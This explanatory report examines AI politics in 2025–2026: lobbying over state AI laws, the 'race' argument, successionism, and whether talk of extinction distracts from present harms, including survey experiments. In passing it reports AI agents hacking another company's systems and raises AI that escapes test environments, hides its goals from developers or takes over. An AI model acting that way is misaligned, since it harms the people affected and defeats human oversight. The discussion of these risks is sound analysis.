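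Federal politicians have tried several times to limit state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan to override them for three years. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal attempt since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

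Officials did not cite replacing humanity as a reason for these policies. In an executive order of January 2025, which revoked earlier AI rules, Trump wrote that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence", as quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*. He said his policy aimed to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the December order, he argued that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies had to be free to innovate. The donors' public reasons are similar. In his manifesto, Andreessen praises growth, free markets and a strong America, and when Leading the Future launched, its leaders talked about jobs, innovation and staying ahead of China.

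A donor who privately welcomed human extinction would have good reason not to say so publicly. But many of the donors own shares in AI companies that would make more money with fewer rules, which is enough to explain their spending without a hidden belief in succession. In December 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman publicly called for standards to make sure that people "remain in control of the future", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This could be public relations, but it is the opposite of what a successionist would ask for.

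Émile Torres's broader label, "pro-extinctionist", is an even worse guide to how people spend their money. Torres applies it to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a network that formed to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections.

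The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state politician running for Congress who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them, which made Bores an obvious target. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the contest accounted for 42% of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries in 2026. Bores lost in June, but the industry gained little because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

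Leading the Future did no better in the general election. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of its other spending that autumn went to candidates in safe seats, which may have earned it some goodwill but could hardly have changed who won. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left.

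There is strong evidence that accelerationists have bought access to politicians, but the evidence that they have got the laws they wanted is mixed. A sympathetic president removed federal rules and attacked state ones, but Congress had still not passed a law to override the states, and voters had turned against the industry.

### "If we don't build it, others will"

Officials have taken up the idea of inevitability much more readily than the idea of succession. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Andreessen had argued more generally two years earlier that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Anthropic makes a similar argument about companies. If powerful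 AI is "coming regardless", the company says, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front than to leave that position to others.

The argument usually has three premises: someone will build superhuman AI whatever we do, whoever builds it first will gain a great and perhaps permanent advantage, and we would use that advantage better than our rivals. The conclusion is that we should build it first.

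The belief that somebody will build superintelligence changes what lawmakers discuss. A senator may begin by asking whether anyone should build it. Once she accepts that somebody will, she only has to decide who should, and an American senator will naturally choose America. Rules that might slow American companies then look like help for China, even if they are meant to keep Americans alive. A Chinese official can reason the same way and conclude that China should build it first.

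The argument is a fairly good reason for not stopping alone. If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies would probably carry on, and the world might end up with equally dangerous AI under an authoritarian government. A lead can also give companies time for safety work. If American companies were a year ahead, they could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still finish first, which they could not do with a one-month lead. The leading country can also offer to stop as part of a negotiation, which its rival may welcome.

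The rival may be racing because we are, but the first premise treats its behaviour as fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* describes an earlier study of government documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four present AI as inevitable and disruptive. Each government can then cite the others' plans as proof that nobody will stop. Promises about AI also attract investors, who want returns, and this makes it harder to change course later.

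A country can also keep building AI while offering to stop if its rival does. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while both were still building them. The argument for racing is not a reason to refuse such talks, but people who say a treaty is hopeless because the other side would cheat often use it as one. Whether cheating could be detected is a separate question about inspections, which negotiators would need to test. If inspectors couldn't detect cheating, the case for racing would be much stronger, but it would still depend on someone being able to control the winning system.

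Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to judge the argument from results. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the company has long expected its lead in AI to give it influence in Washington, which it could use to argue for strong rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim considers it much weaker than a bill already under discussion, and thinks it might even make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. If he is right, Anthropic used its influence to ask for weaker rules than others were proposing. But the bill was only a discussion draft, and Anthropic was also funding a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards.

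The race argument also conflicts with Sutton's reasons for expecting succession. He thinks power will go to the most intelligent beings, whoever builds them. If so, a country that won the race would lose control just as its rival would, so being first would bring it no lasting advantage. Vance's fear of enslavement to Chinese AI makes sense only if the Chinese government could control its AI, at least for a while. Officials who talk about winning assume that humans will still be in charge afterwards.

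### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, is the most direct attempt to connect ideas like these with policy. It compares one text from each of three groups: people who warn of extinction, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); accelerationists, represented by Andreessen; and critics who focus on the harms AI does now, represented by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

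| Text | Aim | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Human survival | Superintelligence with the wrong goals | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Growth and abundance | Stagnation and regulation | Free markets and faster technology |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that serves marginalised communities | AI that deepens inequality | Community control, including the right not to build |

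None of the three texts advocates replacing humanity, and even the accelerationist one advocates a larger human population. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the groups they considered dominant, so this suggests that successionism is not a leading position in policy debates.

They conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. But that condition is an important exception, as it was when they called MIRI fatalistic, and Andreessen's manifesto quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that "the future is open, not predetermined". The texts share a narrower fault, which is that each recommends one kind of solution and gives little attention to the others. A government that relied on any one of them could therefore overlook useful policies.

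Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism almost everywhere in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts many uses of AI into risk categories in advance, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold for large models at 10^26 computing operations. The researchers think such rules assume that officials can predict which systems will be dangerous, and they would prefer regulators to watch what happens and adjust. That is good advice for dealing with a hiring program that turns out to be biased, but it would work less well for a superintelligence that escaped control on its first day.

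*The Stories We Govern By* gives Trump's order of January 2025 as its example of accelerationist policy. The order resembles Andreessen's manifesto in its hostility to regulation and its wish for American supremacy. But the paper says it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter" policymakers' thinking, and suggests interviews to find out. Trump's officials may have learned to think this way from Silicon Valley, or from the Cold War, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

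### The backlash

Some people who reject successionism have a lot of political influence. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, and helped to set up Public First. At Faggella's symposium, he told an audience that mostly disagreed with him that "there is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us". His argument that people can choose to build AI that serves them challenges both the claim that succession is inevitable and the claim that it would be good.

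Pope Leo XIV addressed a far larger audience in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. According to CFR's *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, Leo XIV chose his name deliberately and wrote in response to the digital revolution, especially advances in AI. In a passage that Vox quotes, he warns of new forms of dehumanisation and says "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

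Catholic teaching rejects the successionist premise that a cleverer or happier being could have a better claim to the world, because it holds that every person has dignity as someone made in the image of God. That will not persuade people who don't share the faith. Samuel is also dissatisfied with the Pope's response, because she thinks it values only humans as they are now and doesn't help us decide which changes to ourselves to accept. But an encyclical can still affect politics. *Rerum Novarum* defended trade unions and fair wages, and Catholic parties and unions drew on it for decades. Vance, who is Catholic, told Douthat in an interview that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

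Among politicians, the Republican senator Josh Hawley has come closest to campaigning against successionism. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he said, "The transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth," and argued that AI threatens the common man too (*ICYMI*, 2025, from Senator Hawley's office). His target was transhumanism, not AI successionism, but his objection that a small elite wants to leave ordinary people behind applies to both. Later that month, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the government to test advanced AI systems.

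On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders also uses AI leaders' own words against them, but about jobs. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he cites Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" and OpenAI's aim of building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. People can want to replace every worker without wanting anyone to die, as the founders of Mechanize do. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders does ask whether humans could lose control of the planet, but he relies on a warning from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that outcome.

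Most campaigners for regulation can make their case without criticizing successionists. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. They asked for binding safety standards and independent tests, and for Congress to let states pass stricter laws. They said that the most advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity", and pointed to that summer's incidents involving AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts. They did not mention anyone who would welcome extinction.

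Voters also had more ordinary complaints. In the November 2026 midterm elections, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised both the data centres and AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Successionists' remarks may have added to that anger, but people would have been angry without them.

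By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require companies to keep "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

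## Why do critics call talk of AI extinction a distraction, and what do risk researchers reply?

Most critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms do research on bias, low-paid work or corporate power, and they do not want humanity replaced. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres coined the word "TESCREAL" to criticise a group of movements that includes people who do want humanity replaced. The linguist Emily Bender draws on their work in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) and objects to ideologies that rank people by intelligence and dismiss suffering today for the sake of a vast digital future.

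Some people in the industry make the same claim for other reasons. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, alongside Gebru as someone who makes it. Meta released powerful models for anyone to download, so it had a commercial reason to dislike rules meant to control such models. Gebru wants tougher laws for AI companies, so she and Clegg would want very different policies.

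Swoboda and colleagues also point out that critics have mostly made the charge in the popular media, and that scholars have rarely examined it carefully. One difficulty is that "distraction" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

| What critics say the talk does | What would support them |
|---|---|
| Takes public attention | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or jobs |
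| Takes money and researchers | Funders and scientists would otherwise have worked on present harms |
| Steers law towards remote dangers | Lawmakers drop or delay rules on present harms |
| Advertises AI companies | Investors or customers spend more because of the warnings |
| Wastes time on speculation | The danger is too unlikely or too vague to be worth discussing |

Of the critics' objections, only the claim that extinction risk is speculative bears on whether the danger is real. Talk of extinction may distract people from present problems, but that doesn't show that the risk is unfounded.

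### Attention

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made an influential early version of the claim in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Nature, 2016), arguing that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It would have told doctors to send patients with asthma home, a potentially fatal error because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so its records made them look safe.

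Many scholars shared this worry before ChatGPT existed. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The interviewees complained that popular stories presented AI as either a cure for everything or a threat, and left out its everyday uses. The researchers concluded that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public, but they based this on the interviews and did not measure what the public believed.

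In a June 2023 editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors argued that talk of AI extinction is a distraction. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. A few weeks earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority.

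A common reply is that learning a new reason to fear a technology doesn't usually make its other dangers seem smaller. A family who hears that the chemical plant next door could explode won't mind its fumes any less, and may start to wonder what else the owners haven't told them. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found much the same in experiments with headlines about AI.

This is a good reply to the claim about ordinary people's attention. It works less well for people who have already taken sides, since some campaigners on each side treat the other's concerns as a nuisance. It can also fail in a political debate, where an opponent who hears five worries may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that the campaign against biased AI turned the Trump administration against the word "safety" and made it harder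 to get officials to listen to warnings about superintelligence.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds, whether or not talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens low-paid workers, Black people, women, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London in November 2023. She asked whether it isn't existential for an elderly man when he loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

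Whittaker is right to object to anyone who treats extinction as the only danger that matters. But a person can work to prevent extinction without asking anybody to wait, and extinction would also kill the people she worries about. Nature's editors made the opposite mistake when they reserved the phrase "actual risks" for harms that have already begun.

### Money, researchers and law

People can worry about several AI risks at once, but money and researchers' time are harder to divide. A computer scientist who spends five years on superintelligence can't spend the same five years testing hiring software. In July 2023, the Washington Post reported that Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". It quoted critics who said the people involved were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others".

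Whether work on extinction takes money and researchers away from present harms depends on what those donors and researchers would otherwise have done. A donor who gives because eight billion lives may be at stake might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics, in which case research on bias has lost no funding. But if a government agency has a fixed budget for AI research, each grant for work on extinction leaves less for everything else. Some research also helps with both problems. For example, a method for finding out why a model gave an answer could reveal that it marks down women's job applications or that it is hiding its goals from its developers.

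In a 2023 article for Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and fake pornography among the harms that AI tools already cause. They accused companies' research labs of using frightening talk of "existential risk" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

Suppose a legislature would normally hold six hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If fear of extinction leads it to spend three of them on extinction instead, the critics are right. But if that fear makes politicians interested enough in AI to hold ten hearings, three of them about extinction, present harms get seven hearings instead of six. So we can't tell from the number of extinction hearings alone whether they displaced any on present harms.

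Politicians have limited time, though, and sometimes the critics have a strong case. When the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it concentrated on the most advanced models. More than a hundred organisations and campaigners complained in an open letter that the summit had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI. The declaration governments signed there also mentioned bias and privacy, but meetings of ministers from around the world are rare, and the organisers spent most of this one on other subjects.

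Laws against one kind of harm may also do nothing about another. A rule that applies only to models trained with enormous computing power won't protect a woman from a biased hiring program that runs on an office computer. Some remedies conflict. Letting anyone download a powerful model spreads power, which many critics of big companies want, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

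Other rules help with both kinds of harm. Whistleblower protections, for example, make it easier for an employee to report a biased product or an AI that has escaped its test environment. Rules also affect what later governments can do, because an agency that starts by inspecting hiring software will already have inspectors and legal powers when it needs to inspect something more dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He no longer thinks that campaigners against extinction have hurt those campaigning against present harms. He says the two groups have often helped each other since Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which dealt with both discrimination and the most powerful models, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is good evidence against the broad claim that concern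 about extinction makes laws on present harms less likely, but it doesn't rule out particular cases such as Bletchley, where the organisers had to choose.

### How likely must extinction be to deserve attention?

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of safety. The bigger the possible disaster (the "bang"), the lower the probability needed for it to deserve attention (the "bar").

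His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they learned that the temperature would be below freezing and argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. "When do you want me to launch – next April?" a NASA official asked. Thiokol's managers gave in to the pressure and overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers later put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

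Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could wipe out our species. Airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or about one for every 10 million flights. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, and many AI researchers think the chance is far higher.

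Price answers two objections. One is that the Challenger engineers had evidence, while estimates for AI are guesses. He replies that nobody had large statistical trials of Challenger either, and that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. The other is "Pascal's mugging", named after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens an unimaginable disaster unless you hand over your wallet. If tiny probabilities of huge disasters always counted, you would have to pay him, and NASA could never launch anything. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny".

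His reply to the objection about evidence is only partly convincing. The Thiokol engineers knew the seals well and had seen damage to earlier ones, but nobody has yet been able to examine a superintelligence that got out of control. Bender goes further and argues that "AI" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. She says the systems sold under the name are separate tools built for particular purposes, and none lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined" claims people make for AI. If she is right, experts who estimate the chance of extinction by AI are estimating the risk from something that doesn't exist.

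But a vague word can still cover dangerous things. "Weapon" covers both slingshots and nuclear bombs, and people can still study the bombs. Bender's description also fits a chess program much better than today's language models. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. This doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, but it makes it hard to dismiss losing control of AI as science fiction.

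Price therefore has a strong answer to people who say that the danger is too speculative to discuss, but his rule doesn't determine how much to spend on reducing it. If a million dollars lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it would save 800 lives on average, but if it had no effect on that chance, it would save nobody. The same money might protect thousands of people from wrongful arrest. Price doesn't claim to settle this, but he recommends that one community study both kinds of risk, partly to avoid inefficient specialisation.

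He says the burden of proof should fall more heavily on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do so much harm. The same rule can count against some warnings, because if frightening talk made companies race faster or gave a few of them too much power, it could make a catastrophe more likely, and that possibility would also deserve attention.

### When present harms add up

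The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and extinction are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. She counts both human extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes.

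Her example combines manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which makes the others worse. People who have seen too many fake videos stop believing real warnings. A government they no longer trust finds it harder to help those who lose their jobs, and angry, frightened people are easier to manipulate. A large cyberattack on the power supply might then start a collapse, although a healthier society would have repaired the damage in a few weeks.

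If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who fights disinformation or insecure software may also be reducing existential risk, so it makes little sense to accuse either camp of distracting from the other. Andrew Critch's slow economic route to extinction is similar, though it starts from automation rather than a wide range of social harms.

Her argument works better for some harms than for others. It is easy to see how failing power grids could contribute to a collapse, but much harder to see how a biased hiring program would. Societies have also survived wars, plagues and terrible governments, so the claim that AI's smaller harms could add up to a permanent collapse needs its own evidence. And a society that had dealt with all these smaller harms could still build a superintelligence it couldn't control.

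Critics such as Hanna and Bender may not want this kind of help either. A wrongful arrest is bad because it harms the man arrested, and the police should stop making such arrests even if they have no effect on the survival of civilisation. If funders supported only work that might prevent a collapse, they would neglect people like him. Kasirzadeh shows that the two camps have more in common than they think, but people still have to divide money and time between them.

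### The argument after September 2026

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe.

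Researchers had resigned over safety before without drawing as much attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks the hacking incident and breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had made people more receptive to such warnings by September. He also thinks the story spread because fear is simple and hard to ignore.

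Critics responded within days. The science writer Philip Ball repeated the distraction claim in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI's future. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he called extinction a story the industry had imposed. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) pointed to the damage AI was already doing, and warned that exaggerating its abilities encourages people to use it in war and health care before it is ready.

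Coxon had tried to answer in advance the charge that such warnings are advertising. He wrote that they were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sounded more worried in private than in the press. Nature's editors had already written in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the charge again in October, arguing that warnings of extinction can help sell the technology by making it sound powerful. On this view, a customer who hears that AI could outwit humanity will assume it can handle her accounts.

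Scott Alexander gives the fullest answer in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which points out that researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried. Alexander also notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

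This is convincing evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still attract investors. Gary Marcus accepts that many people at the companies believe what they say, but argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that ten years of such talk have mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. His argument has some merit, since fear of dangerous AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But AI products were also selling, which gave investors an ordinary reason to invest, and Marcus would need to separate the effect of sales from the effect of the warnings. His argument also gives people more reason to avoid starting another AI company in response to the fear than to stay quiet about extinction.

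Critics' most forceful argument was about law. Matt Stoller argued in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. In October, Gebru told Democracy Now! that claims about extinction were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She accused AI leaders of promoting their faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws.

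Alexander calls such plots "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that your product might kill them is a risky way to avoid regulation when members of Congress are proposing strict bills. But a company can ask for rules that suit it without any plot, as Anthropic may have done with the draft bill that Hashim criticised.

Critics also accuse company leaders and officials of avoiding responsibility for AI. Barrett says that chief executives such as Amodei and Sam Altman talk as if they were passive witnesses to an inevitable danger that somebody else should prevent. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, similarly objects to letting companies "launder responsibility" for tools they created. Bender gives the example of Albania, whose prime minister announced in 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide who won public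 contracts. Bender argues that awarding contracts takes judgement, and that officials who accept a chatbot's output as the decision are shirking the job voters gave them.

People who fear extinction can accept this criticism without giving up their fear. A company that has warned of a danger can't easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes our extinction. Many critics and risk researchers could share that objection.

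By November, some critics who called extinction talk a distraction no longer denied the danger. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick says that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he fears that if people think only about AI killing everyone, they won't discuss how to use it to help workers instead of replacing them, or how to keep it from damaging schools and make it a good tutor. He has a point about employment, because companies are making those choices now. But the midterm votes against data centres came the day after his interview appeared, so more ordinary complaints about AI still mattered in politics after eight weeks of headlines about extinction.

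## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Until 2024, hardly anyone on either side of the debate had tried to measure whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. There is now good evidence about what people worry about after reading about extinction. The evidence about effects on news coverage, funding, research and law is weaker, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings of 2023.

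### The headline experiments

The most direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the hypotheses and methods for all three before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick a hypothesis to suit the results.

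Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as the New York Times might have written them.

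Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. They later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

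| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
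| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four tests would probably come out below 0.05 by luck. They adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

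The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only the February rise is clear enough to rule out chance. In the June experiment, people in all the groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

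Critics fear that reading about the end of humanity may make a biased hiring program seem less important by comparison, and they can cite the fall of 0.42 in May as evidence. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment found a small rise instead. Judging by the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the true effect in June probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with the June result. The two experiments differed, though. Half of the participants in May were British, and each participant rated one statement about each type of risk. The participants in June were American and rated all the statements. The May result was probably a fluke, but the experiment is worth repeating in Britain.

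The meaning of the "impact" scores is also unclear. People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and benefits, although the death of everyone would do more damage than a wave of misinformation. They may have been expressing a general level of concern rather than estimating damage.

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about present harms, at least straight away. But participants read only five headlines, and someone who reads about extinction every week for a year might react differently. Having ChatGPT rewrite the headlines made the groups easier to compare, but it may also have removed details that make real warnings gripping, such as a named scientist giving up a well-paid job. Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. A person can give both bias and extinction an 8, while newspaper editors have to decide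 which story goes on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two experiments, but they base their published conclusion on the ratings. They did not measure effects on news space, budgets or legislation.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to current ones. This is more careful than the paper's title and fits the results better. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the findings. It calls them "rather definitive" and suggests that extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did, but the June results give little support for any rise. One of the post's readers pointed out that worry about present harms might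 still reduce worry about extinction. The same experiments could help answer that, since one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones.

### News coverage and searches

Extinction takes up less of the news than critics of extinction talk tend to suggest. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to identify the harms mentioned in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm, about half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Only 7.24% mentioned existential risks, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias alone.

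Environmental damage appeared in 1.86% of the articles, and extinction got about four times as much coverage. A campaigner who worries about the water and electricity that data centres use could fairly complain about that gap, but it doesn't show that coverage of either topic reduced coverage of the other.

These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample of 1,060 harms and found that the model had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. Their software could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented. A long front-page story about extinction counts the same as a passing mention of bias. The figures also combine the whole period, so they don't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the extinction warnings of spring 2023.

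*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, published in the year before the boom in generative AI. It found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Someone would need to analyse later articles in the same way to find out whether the balance changed.

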